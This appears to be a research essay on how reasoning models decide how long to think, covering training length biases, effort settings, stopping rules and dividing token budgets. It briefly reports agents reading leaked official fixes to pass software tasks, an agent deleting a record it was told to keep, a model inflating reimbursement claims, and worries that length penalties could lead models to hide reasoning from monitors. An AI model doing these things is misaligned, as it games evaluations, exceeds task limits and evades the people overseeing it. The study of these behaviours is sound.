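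In a third model, which reads images as well as text, the training data determined whether answers grew or shrank. Its answers got steadily shorter when it was trained with GSPO on questions about charts, diagrams and other images, but longer when Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set of harder mathematics problems. Its average score on six tests was 43.6% in both cases. LUSPO scored about two points higher with either set of data, so preventing the collapse in length was probably not the main reason for its advantage.

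Changing the reward can also make reasoning grow longer where it had been getting shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. When they used GRPO with a reward for correct, properly formatted answers, the model's reasoning shrank almost to nothing. They then added a reward from a second model, which judged the reasoning against a list of criteria, such as whether it ruled out wrong options by citing particular sounds. Longer reasoning could satisfy more criteria, and the model's reasoning grew throughout training, within a cap of 1,024 tokens for the whole response. A length penalty kept the reasoning's length stable.

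The untrained model scored 65.2% on MMAU, a test of audio understanding. After training with plain GRPO, the model did almost no reasoning and scored 75.2%. Adding the judge's reward raised the score to 77.2%, and adding a length penalty as well raised it to 78.0%. If each success were worth $1, the 2.8-point gain over plain GRPO would be worth 2.8 cents per question, while even 1,024 tokens would cost only about a cent at $10 per million. But the judge's criteria may have improved the model in ways unrelated to length. Yu and colleagues also did not test whether GRPO's division by length caused the collapse in reasoning.

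### Preferences, teachers and token limits

Developers often train models on human preferences too. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model trained to predict their choices supplies the reward for further training. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to reward length. In the standard method, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the better of two equally long answers 75% of the time. The extra length then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the reward, which is more than a third of the ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, that the extra quality adds.

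Raters usually judge the visible answer, not the reasoning, so it is less certain how their preferences affect the number of reasoning tokens. The audio experiment is a closer parallel because its judge read the reasoning itself. It shows that rewards from such a judge can lengthen reasoning, although the judge was a language model rather than a person.

A model can also learn how long to reason by imitation. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher model's reasoning token by token, including where it stops. A stopping point that was right for the teacher may be wrong for the student. Suppose the teacher follows the worked example and stops at 7,600 tokens, while the student progresses half as fast (4,000 in place of 2,000 in the curve) but costs only $1 per million tokens. The student's best stopping point is then about 21,700 tokens, and copying the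 teacher loses about 12 cents per task. Imitation makes the student think too little in this example, but it could make the student think too much on problems it finds easy.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much reasoning a distilled model and three others could do without. They cut off each correct chain of reasoning after each step in turn and made the model answer immediately. They counted all steps after the earliest cut that gave a correct answer as redundant. Across the four models and two sets of mathematics problems, 61% to 93% of the steps were redundant. For the distilled model, the share was 68% on grade-school problems and 61% on competition problems, compared with 78% and 69% for its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model therefore had much of its teacher's redundancy, but finding out how much it had copied would require training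 it on shortened versions of the same reasoning.

The measure also overstates waste. A model may need later steps to find out that its first idea was right, and an early forced answer may be correct by luck. When Zhai and colleagues had a different model answer from the same partial reasoning, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to rewards that ignore length. They report a theorem that under any such reward, no finite average amount of thinking is optimal, whatever the training algorithm or data. Like the earlier argument about rewards that don't penalize tokens, the theorem holds only if more thinking always helps. It also doesn't determine what training will produce, since the audio model's reasoning nearly vanished under a reward that ignored length.

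Some habits of reasoning come from pretraining. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, already produced phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made such self-reflection more frequent, but answers that contained it were not necessarily more accurate. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three reasoning models correct solutions to AIME problems. The models often disregarded them and kept reasoning, in many cases to a wrong answer. Checking a supplied solution is reasonable, since it could be wrong, but continuing past a correct one to a wrong answer suggests that the models are poor at detecting when a problem is solved.

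A token limit during training encourages a model to finish in time, but not to save tokens well below the limit. Liu, Yin and colleagues used a softer limit in their text experiments, with a deduction that began at 28,672 tokens and rose to 0.3 points at the maximum of 32,768. If a correct answer earns one point and is worth $1, the deduction is zero for the first 28,672 tokens and about $73 per million tokens after that. It is less clear whether the resulting habits outlast the limit. Zhao and colleagues' model may be an example, since it solved no larger a share of problems when its cap was quadrupled.

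### Useless steps that came before a right answer

When an answer earns a high reward, training usually reinforces everything the model wrote before it, including steps that contributed nothing. The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares such steps to vestigial organs, which evolution leaves in place after they lose their function.

Its main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Early in training, the model may happen to approve a Canadian after writing about the applicant's income. The reward reinforces both the decision and the remarks about income. Later the model may learn to apply the rule directly when it gives its answer, but training does not discourage the remarks unless it penalizes the use of tokens.

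Andy Arditi, who had helped create the loan model, tested this explanation by making the trained model answer without reasoning. Its decisions matched the hidden rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, they matched 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion is too strong, because the error rate rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7%, and random guessing might match the rule about half the time. The experiment does show that the model could often match the rule without reasoning. A reader who had trained another model to file reimbursement claims reported a clearer case, in which the model kept inflating the claims even after the reader deleted its reasoning.

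Rewarding individual steps instead of only the final answer can remove some useless steps. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) reports that on one problem, a model trained this way no longer checked itself repeatedly in any of 16 attempts, as long as the first half of its reasoning contained no errors. This fits the idea that crediting every step for the final result helps to preserve the useless ones.

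Other explanations of odd reasoning remain conjectures. An OpenAI model learned to omit words such as "the" and "is", and *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that this happened because some attempts ran out of room or time and received no reward. OpenAI's o3 has written strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Repeating a word is hardly an efficient code, and a comment on the essay *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* proposes that such language is drift, which persists because nothing in training discourages it.

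### Will cost pressure remove these biases?

One could reply that these are bugs that developers will find and fix under pressure to cut costs. Some fixes are very easy. Dr. GRPO changes only a few lines of code, and readers of *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggested that a length penalty would remove most useless steps, a point the post largely accepts. Developers also pay for excess length during training. Over 30 million attempts, roughly the number Thinking Machines used for Inkling, 1,000 unnecessary tokens per attempt would cost about $150,000 at $5 per million tokens.

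The record so far is less encouraging. Five PPO implementations contained the faulty division, and the growth in length it helped cause looked like progress. GSPO kept the division after Liu, Chen and colleagues published their correction, because its designers were solving a different problem. LUSPO removes the division but not the limits that discard more wrong answers than correct ones, so part of the imbalance remains. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, and large companies may have privately corrected the same faults or introduced others.

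Developers are most likely to notice a bias in reasoning length if it affects benchmark scores or total bills. GSPO's short answers were associated with a loss of 17 points on AIME 2025 for the larger model, which a developer would notice once there was a better algorithm to compare it with. Long wrong answers are easier to miss. In the worked example, the agent fails 12% of the time. If each failed attempt continued uselessly from 7,600 tokens to 30,000, the average cost would rise by only 2.7 cents per task. On tasks that the agent fails 70% of the time, the same extra tokens would add about 16 cents. Cost pressure should therefore lead developers to correct this bias sooner in products that attempt very hard problems.

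Some biases in reasoning length would not change average token use. Suppose training lengthens wrong answers by 2,400 tokens and shortens correct ones by 800. If three quarters of the answers are correct, the average length stays the same. A developer who adjusts a length penalty until average token use looks reasonable would leave this pattern in place. To find it, the developer would have to measure right and wrong answers separately, and correcting it would also require knowing which failing attempts were worth continuing.

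Developers may also tolerate some waste deliberately. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* advises against a length penalty because it could teach a model to hide more of its reasoning in fewer, innocent-looking words. People who monitor models for bad behaviour might prefer longer reasoning that they can read, even if it uses more compute.

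## How well models decide when to stop thinking about one task

Models adapt how they think to the problem, at least to some extent, even when their training doesn't reward saving computation. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested this with a logic puzzle. The model sees several trials, each showing which variables were on or off and what the outcome was. It also gets the rule, for example that the outcome is positive only if two particular variables are both on, and must work out which two they are.

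A solver can check each pair of variables in turn against every trial, or it can go through the trials one by one and strike out the pairs each trial rules out. The two methods take a similar number of steps in the worst case. Elimination often finishes sooner, but the solver has to keep track of which pairs remain.

Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables and gave them to two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models. Another model classified the strategy in each response, and its labels matched human labels for 86% of 100 checked responses. The models mostly checked pairs when there were very few variables, and used elimination more as the number of variables grew.

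The main exceptions were XOR, the rule that exactly one of the two variables must be on, and its opposite. The Qwen models kept checking pairs on these puzzles however many variables there were. This makes sense because a trial under XOR rules out many pairs but rarely a whole variable, so a list of the remaining candidate variables is awkward to maintain. When both variables must be on, by contrast, a single positive outcome rules out every variable that was off.

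Hu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them compelling evidence that resource rationality emerges without a reward for it. They tried to predict the strategy from the number of possible pairs, the number of trials and the interaction between the two. The pseudo R², a measure of fit that is zero when the predictors are useless and near one when they are almost perfect, was 0.16. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147. Misclassified responses may explain some of the poor fit, but the size of the puzzle clearly left much of the choice undetermined. The models may also have picked up the habit from worked solutions in their training text. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning might reflect the models' difficulty in keeping track of information rather than a deliberate allocation of effort.

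Adapting to difficulty is also much easier than stopping at the right time. The experiment set no penalty for using tokens and did not measure whether the last thousand were worth generating. The result therefore supports only the weakest version of the forecast, that models use more tokens on harder problems.

### What a higher effort setting buys

Sun and colleagues measured how much computation models use, and how often they succeed, at different effort settings. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6, on four benchmarks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro). Each model made several attempts at every mathematics and science question, but only one per effort level at each of the longer agent tasks.

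The clearest evidence of overthinking comes from tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not have added any successes. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, moving from low to extra-high effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost rose from 27 cents to $1.24. The agent made nearly twice as many model calls, and since each call reprocesses the history, input costs alone rose from 17 cents to 60 cents.

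Some increase would be reasonable, because a user who requests more effort presumably cares more about success. But an optimal agent would increase its computation much less on easy tasks. In the router example's easy task, where 500 replaces 2,000 in the success curve, raising the value of success from $1 to $100 raises the optimal number of tokens from about 2,600 to 4,900, which is less than double. Using 2.5 times as many tokens would be optimal only if success became about 2,500 times as valuable, and Sol's 4.5-fold increase would be optimal only if it became nearly a hundred million times as valuable. Real success curves may flatten more slowly than this one, and an agent can't be sure in advance that a task is easy. Still, these increases are what we would expect if the effort setting multiplied computation on every task, rather than setting a limit that the agent approaches only when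 it needs to.

Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On the tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning. There was no charge for reasoning tokens, but the input charge rose from 0.2 cents at low effort to 2.6 cents. Counting only reasoning tokens can therefore make an agent seem economical when it is reasoning less but making more calls.

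Models sometimes failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models did so between their lowest and highest settings. When Sol went from high to extra-high effort, it solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved. Luck alone could produce these losses, so they don't establish that too much thinking does harm. If a task's chance of success rises from 50% at low effort to 60% at high effort, a single run at each level will show a success followed by a failure 20% of the time. Sun and colleagues checked this using DeepSWE, another software benchmark, which had four runs per task at each level. They still found losses, at rates they describe as comparable to chance.

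Some of the gains from higher effort were misleading too. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each project's history, which could include the official fix. Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%, the same as its rate at low effort. The extra computation seems to have mainly helped Sol find the answer instead of working it out. However, with only 44 tasks, the test could have missed a modest real benefit, and some models did still improve with effort. Kimi K3, for example, went from 55% at low effort to 70% at its maximum.

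Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both ends of the effort range, it averaged 6.6 checks at the low end and 12.3 at the high end. Extra checks are useful if they catch errors, but they don't always address what the user wants. When asked to clean up a software repository, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote the project's history and deleted a record the task required it to keep. Its run at a lower effort level passed.

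### Choosing effort before and after a first attempt

Sun and colleagues tested whether models can choose their own effort level for each task, which could help if no fixed level suits every task. They showed models a task description and asked for the lowest level that would still solve it. The models' choices had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random.

This is a serious but narrow failure of metareasoning. The models had to choose before starting the task, and at low effort. The prompt included a warning that thinking takes time and money, but no price for thinking or value for success, so it tested whether models can predict difficulty, not whether they can weigh costs against benefits. A model might judge much better after a few minutes on the task, once it has seen whether its first idea works.

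For comparison, Sun and colleagues calculated what a perfect router would have achieved by picking the cheapest successful run of each task after seeing the results. With one run per level, this standard is too demanding. Suppose a task has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five levels. The router will appear to solve it 97% of the time, because that is how often at least one run succeeds, but no rule for choosing a level in advance could beat 50%.

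A simpler method worked better. It starts every task at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an external check shows that the first attempt failed. Its median saving compared with always using the highest effort, counting both attempts, was 25% on the mathematics problems, 42% on the science questions and 16% on the corrected software tasks. Every model succeeded at least as often on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks, but only four cost less, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88% more.

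A short calculation shows when escalation saves money. Let a low-effort attempt cost L and succeed with probability p, and let a high-effort attempt cost H. Starting low costs L + (1 − p) × H on average, which is less than H when

p > L / H.

If a low-effort attempt uses a quarter as much computation as a high-effort one, trying it first saves computation only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. In practice the success rate must be somewhat higher, because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be the ones that need more computation.

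Escalation has one advantage in this comparison because it allows a second attempt and the fixed setting does not. Sun and colleagues therefore used the DeepSWE runs to compare three policies that each allow one retry after a failure. The table gives each policy's success rate and average cost per task, where "high" means extra-high effort.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
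|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

The best policy depends on what a success is worth. For Sol, escalating instead of retrying at low effort costs about $12 per additional task solved, and starting at high effort instead of escalating costs about $73 per additional task. Escalating is therefore best if a success is worth between about $12 and $73. Luna solves almost nothing at low effort, so a low-effort first attempt is mostly wasted, and starting at high effort is better whenever a success is worth more than about 87 cents.

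The case for escalation is stronger when waiting time is counted. On Terminal-Bench, escalation made GPT-5.6 Terra only 4.8% cheaper than extra-high effort when Sun and colleagues counted just the bill, but 19.5% cheaper when they also counted the user's time at the average American wage.

Escalation depends on a reliable check, which many users lack. Like a good router, escalation improves the product without improving the model's own judgement. An agent without such a check would have to recognise its own failures, which these experiments did not test.

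### More thinking without better results

On some tasks, extra thinking helps little because the model lacks an ability that thinking can't supply. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built a visual test with tasks such as following a rope through a tangle or counting irregular patches of fabric. Three people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at its highest effort, at nearly a hundred times the cost. Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost.

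At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 used an average of 22,500 tokens per item. At $10 per million tokens, that costs about 22 cents per item and raises accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than about $2.70. For most purposes, the best response would have been to give up quickly or try something else. Agents built on Claude Fable 5 that could write and run their own image-analysis code solved 51% of the items, though at $7.63 each. An agent on this test therefore needs to choose the right kind of computation, because no rule for when to stop ordinary reasoning could make up for choosing the wrong kind.

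Extra effort can also make results worse. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 computer tasks in which other agents had given outdated or contradictory reports. The agent had to establish the facts, repair the problem and finish properly, for example by releasing files it had locked. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models pictures from inside a physical apparatus and asked which of its external controls someone had operated. The table shows success rates at low and high effort.

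| Test | Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting reports | Claude Opus 5 | 23.5% | 25.2% |
| Conflicting reports | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| Conflicting reports | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Conflicting reports | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| Hidden controls | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| Hidden controls | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% | 8.0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash did worst. At high effort it reached the limit of 20 steps on 89% of tasks because it fell into repetitive loops, and reasoning made up 90% of its tokens. It cost $39.54 per solved task, compared with $0.72 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5 reached the limit on only 0.5% of tasks, and reasoning made up under 9% of its tokens. But raising Opus 5 from medium to high effort added $386 to the cost of the 600 tasks without solving any more of them.

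Agents that run out of steps are not always wasting them. When Lai and colleagues doubled the limit to 40 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate rose from 13% to 29%, so the original limit had cut off useful work. Other agents stopped too soon on their own. GPT-6 Astra solved 28.7% of the tasks, the highest rate in the main comparison, which did not include Gemini 3.8 Flash. It almost never reached its limit, but it often ended a task without releasing a lock or handing work over to another agent. A few more steps would have added little to the work it had already done.

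The effect of extra effort also varied within a single test. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on an apparatus with driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on one that showed stress in transparent material. Each apparatus had only ten episodes, so the fall could be chance. Lin and colleagues' comparison is recent, from November 2026, but GPT-6.1 Sol is older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. The table gives the forecast some support, because the models that lost most from extra effort were weak and the strongest model gained most.

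### Do larger models need fewer tokens?

If greater capability made models more efficient, larger models should solve a given problem with less reasoning. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, and finding an item in a list. Each task can be made harder by making the input longer.

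Larger models could handle much longer inputs. The smallest model could typically add a list of up to about 26 numbers, and the largest could add about 364. But when models of different sizes solved problems of the same length, they used about the same number of tokens. On the list-lookup task, the estimated exponent relating token use to model size was −0.03 (95% interval −0.32 to 0.25). Each token takes more computation to generate in a larger model, so an answer of the same length does too.

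The result may not hold for models in general. All five learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so they may simply have copied how long it reasons. Adding a hundred numbers also takes about a hundred steps for any model, so even a clever one can save few tokens. Laber and colleagues suggest a third reason, that training usually rewards correct answers and not short ones.

*When2Think* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. On a set of mathematics problems, smaller reasoning models used more tokens than larger ones and were less accurate, both among the Olmo-3 models and in the family Laber and colleagues studied. The two findings may be compatible, because Laber and colleagues counted tokens only in correct answers. If small models fail more often and their wrong answers are long, they will use more tokens overall even when their correct answers use no more than a large model's.

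Neither comparison measures how well the models decide when to stop, because token counts alone cannot show whether a model is more likely to succeed after a given amount of thinking or better at choosing when to stop.

### Stopping partway through an attempt

Researchers have tried to separate the two by interrupting models while they think. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2024 Xingyu Chen and others found that models kept reasoning after they had reached a solution, especially on simple problems. In 2025 Su and others found that longer reasoning was not consistently more accurate, and Gema and others reported that on selected tasks accuracy fell as the reasoning budget grew, a pattern called inverse scaling. Wang and others described the opposite fault, underthinking.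 Much of this literature uses "overthinking" for any reasoning that doesn't improve the answer, regardless of how much computation it uses.

Guan and colleagues tried to measure excess reasoning directly. They cut each chain of reasoning at many points, asked the model for 16 answers at each point, and found the earliest point with the highest accuracy. Across six open models and four sets of questions, 64% of reasoning tokens came after that point. Accuracy at the end of the chain was 9 percentage points below its peak.

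Both figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly high by luck. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is 50% throughout a chain. With 16 answers at each of about 33 points, the highest-scoring point will be around 75% correct, so the method would show a loss of 25 percentage points even though nothing had changed. Answers are more consistent than this in most chains, so the real distortion is smaller, but it should be greatest on questions the model answers inconsistently. The reported loss was 17 points on the graduate-level science questions, which are multiple choice, and only 1.8 on the mathematics set MATH.

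Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) avoided this kind of hindsight in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They found 379 points at which a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a MATH problem, then let it continue four separate times from each. Because the answer was already right, further thinking could only lower accuracy, and it did so by 3.6 percentage points on average. From 348 of the points, the model kept the right answer all four times. Most of the losses came from a few problems.

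Zhou and colleagues also explain why earlier studies could make long reasoning look harmful. Researchers often plot the accuracy of the chains still running at each length. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the running chains falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. For the small model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but the average dropped by 16.8 points because successful chains finished and were no longer counted. This effect cannot explain the drops for the Gemini models in the table above, because those comparisons cover the same tasks at both effort levels.

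To find out how much better stopping could help, Zhou and colleagues calculated an oracle result, in which each chain stops at its best checkpoint, chosen using the right answer. The oracle raised the small model's accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% and cut its average token use by 39%, from 2,808 to 1,713. If a correct answer is worth $1 and tokens cost $10 per million, the model nets about 74.5 cents per problem and the oracle 77.4. By this measure, the model lost only about 4% of the available value, even though it used far more tokens than necessary. A model with 7 billion parameters lost about 5%.

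No practical rule could match an oracle that knows the answers, so the avoidable loss from thinking too long is even smaller. But the oracle could only stop chains early, and the 4,096-token limit had already cut off 44% of the small model's chains. The figures therefore exclude any loss from giving the model too few tokens.

### Rules for when to stop

The right rule compares stopping now with continuing. Let a be the chance that the answer available now is correct, b the chance that the final answer will be correct if the model continues, and k the expected number of further tokens. With success worth V and tokens costing P each, continuing gains

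V × (b − a) − P × k.

Many methods estimate the chance that an answer is right now, but not the chance that it would be right after more thinking. Suppose two attempts each have a 60% chance of being right if stopped now, and another 2,000 tokens would raise the first to 75% and the second to 61%. At $10 per million tokens, continuing costs 2 cents per attempt. If a right answer is worth $1, continuing gains an average of 13 cents on the first attempt and loses 1 cent on the second, but a rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence must treat both the same way. *OS-Pruner* (2026) proves that such a rule can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule, even with the best possible threshold.

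A model can be much more likely to reach the right answer if it continues than if it stops immediately. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into the model's reasoning at 90 points where it had the right answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue, almost as often as without the false correction. Continuing was worth the extra computation at these points. A rule that stopped as soon as the model settled on a new answer could have stopped it before it recovered from the false correction.

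Existing stopping rules often save tokens but lose too much accuracy. Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 of them on the small model's chains, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. One rule, which stopped when successive answers agreed, saved about 1,200 tokens per problem but lowered accuracy by 12 points. At $10 per million tokens, that saving justifies the lost accuracy only if a correct answer is worth less than about 10 cents.

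Training a model to stop seems more promising. *Settle* (2026) trains the model itself to decide when to end its reasoning, using examples of points after which its answer no longer changed. Under a 4,096-token cap, the trained model used 6.8% fewer tokens than the original and was 7 points more accurate. In Oh and Lee (2026), *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, a small separate program reads an agent's reasoning and decides when the agent has thought enough to act. On a simulated shopping website, the program cut reasoning tokens by 42% with a similar success rate.

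### Measuring the distance from the optimum

None of these experiments measures how far a leading model is from the best stopping policy at a stated price. The methods for doing so already exist, and an experiment could combine them as follows:

1. Choose tasks with checkable answers, and state the value of success and the price of tokens in the prompt.
2. Let the model work normally, and record where it stops.
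3. Save its state at regular points, including some beyond its natural stopping point, where the software prevents it from finishing.
4. From each saved state, sample many immediate answers and many fresh continuations, to estimate a, b and k.
5. Use half of the samples to work out a stopping policy that relies only on what the model could know at the time, and the other half to score it.
6. Report how many tokens separate the model from this policy and how much value it loses.

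The fifth step avoids overstating the oracle's performance by using hindsight, whether that means using the right answer or picking the luckiest measurements. The third step matters because most current methods can detect only overthinking. They can't detect when a model stops too early, because it never produces the reasoning that would have helped.

Changing the stated stakes and prices would then test whether the model adjusts its token use by the right amount. The measurements from step 4 can be used to predict how many tokens a tenfold increase in the value of success should add on each kind of task. A model would fail if it did not adjust its token use, or if it multiplied it by the same factor on easy and hard tasks, even if its average use looked reasonable.

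The experiment would be expensive to run on a leading model. Guan and colleagues' benchmark required 70.5 billion reasoning tokens, which would cost about $700,000 at $10 per million, although small open models are far cheaper to run. Experimenters must also be able to interrupt a model's reasoning and restart it from a saved point. Customers who cannot see the reasoning cannot do this, so only the developer could run the full experiment on many commercial models. Outsiders can still vary the effort setting and the stated stakes, but with three to six effort settings they can locate the optimum only roughly.

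## How well models divide a limited budget among several tasks

An agent that can always buy more tokens usually loses little by overthinking one task. In the worked example, using 10,000 tokens instead of 7,600 loses about one cent. The same mistake loses much more when several tasks share a fixed budget, because the extra 2,400 tokens could have given a second, identical task a 63% chance of success, worth 63 cents. A subscriber close to a usage limit faces this problem, as does a coding agent with a backlog of bugs and a spending cap. Dividing a fixed budget tests metareasoning more sharply than comparing effort settings on single tasks, since the agent must judge what each task is worth relative to the rest.

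### The shadow price of a token

Suppose an agent has 6,000 tokens for three tasks. Each task follows the success curve from the worked example, with a constant of 500 for the easy task, 2,000 for the medium one and 4,000 for the hard one. Success is worth $3 on the hard task and $1 on each of the others. The table compares three ways of dividing the tokens.

| Task | Equal division | One task at a time | Best division |
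|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, worth $1 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 980 |
| Medium, worth $1 | 2,000 | 3,400 | 1,130 |
| Hard, worth $3 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,890 |
| Total expected value | $2.51 | $1.63 | $2.84 |

If the budget is divided equally, one more token would add about 0.003 cents to the expected value of the easy task and 0.041 cents to that of the hard one, so moving tokens from the easy task to the hard one raises the total. The agent should keep moving tokens until the next one would add the same amount on every task, which here is about 0.026 cents. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this amount the shadow price, meaning the gain in total value from adding one token to the budget.

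The shadow price plays the same role as the price of computation on a single task, but it comes from the limited budget instead of a price list. In this example it is $255 per million tokens, more than 25 times the $10 that a customer would pay. The middle column of the table shows the result for an agent that uses the $10 price and takes the tasks in order. It thinks about the easy task until another token is worth less than the 0.001 cents it costs, spends the rest of its budget on the medium task, and never starts the most valuable one.

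Some tasks should get no tokens. The first token on the medium task adds 0.045 cents, so the agent should skip that task if the shadow price is higher, which happens when the budget is below about 2,300 tokens.

Comparing the value of the next token on each task is not enough when the first tokens achieve nothing. Suppose two identical tasks each need 1,000 tokens before there is any chance of success, and the budget is 1,500. Dividing the budget equally solves neither, so the agent should abandon one task and use the whole budget on the other. Wan and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they sorted a small model's answers to mathematics problems by length. Very short answers almost always failed, and success rose steeply with length before levelling off. Their rule therefore also requires a task's expected value to exceed its total number of tokens multiplied by the shadow price.

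Their further claim that exactly one shadow price makes the demand for tokens match the budget is not always true. In the example with two identical tasks, any price low enough to justify one task justifies both, so no price picks out just one. The agent has to search among combinations of tasks, and Conitzer and Sandholm showed how hard such a search can become.

Wan and colleagues built a program called CLEAR that divides tokens among questions before a model starts answering them. A small predictor estimates how long each answer needs to be. CLEAR then searches for a suitable shadow price and gives each question a token limit, which may be zero. With an average of 256 tokens per question, accuracy on a mostly easy set of mathematics problems was 33% with CLEAR and 9% with equal division. On a more balanced set, it was 14.6% with CLEAR and 3% with equal division. With 2,048 tokens per question,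 the two methods did about equally well.

Most of this gain came from abandoning questions. A cruder rule, which gave tokens to the questions with the shortest predicted answers until the budget ran out, scored 32.8% on the mostly easy set. Giving every question tokens in proportion to its predicted length scored only 1.8%, because nearly all the questions got too few tokens to finish. An agent that gives harder questions more tokens may do worse than one that ignores difficulty.

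### Exams with visible points

CLEAR makes the decisions for the model, whereas *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how models divide a budget themselves. Models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The prompt contained all the questions with their point values, the total number of reasoning tokens available, and an instruction to get the highest possible score. Models could work in any order, skip questions and return to them. The study used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4.

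Fan and colleagues used the question labels in each model's reasoning to estimate how many tokens it spent on each question. The table shows the rank correlation between this spending and three features of the questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that questions ranking higher on a feature always got more tokens, and −1 that they always got fewer.

| Feature | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
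|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, and they neglected the later ones more as the exams got longer. The five open models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached 23% of the questions in the longest exams.

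Working through the questions in order is harmless if they all look equally worthwhile. The more serious failure is that a question's point value hardly affected how much computation models spent on it. In this part of the experiment, each question was randomly assigned a value between 1 and 15 points. If all the questions were equally difficult, an optimal agent would spend more on those worth more, and the correlation between point value and computation spent would be strongly positive. Differences in difficulty would weaken that correlation, but they should not bring it close to zero.

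The models also chose their questions badly. Fan and colleagues gave each model each question individually, with up to 40,960 tokens, to estimate which questions offered the most points per token. In ten-question exams, the questions a model worked on overlapped by 59% with an equally large set of the best ones, the same as random choice would achieve, and by 76% with the earliest ones. About 32% of reasoning tokens went to questions the model had failed when given them individually. One failed attempt doesn't prove that the model can't answer a question, so working on some of them may have been reasonable.

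Another version of the exam gave the most points to the easiest questions. When these questions came last instead of first, the two DeepSeek models' scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points, because the models still tended to start at the beginning. Qwen3-32B had a slight tendency to start from the end, and its score did not fall.

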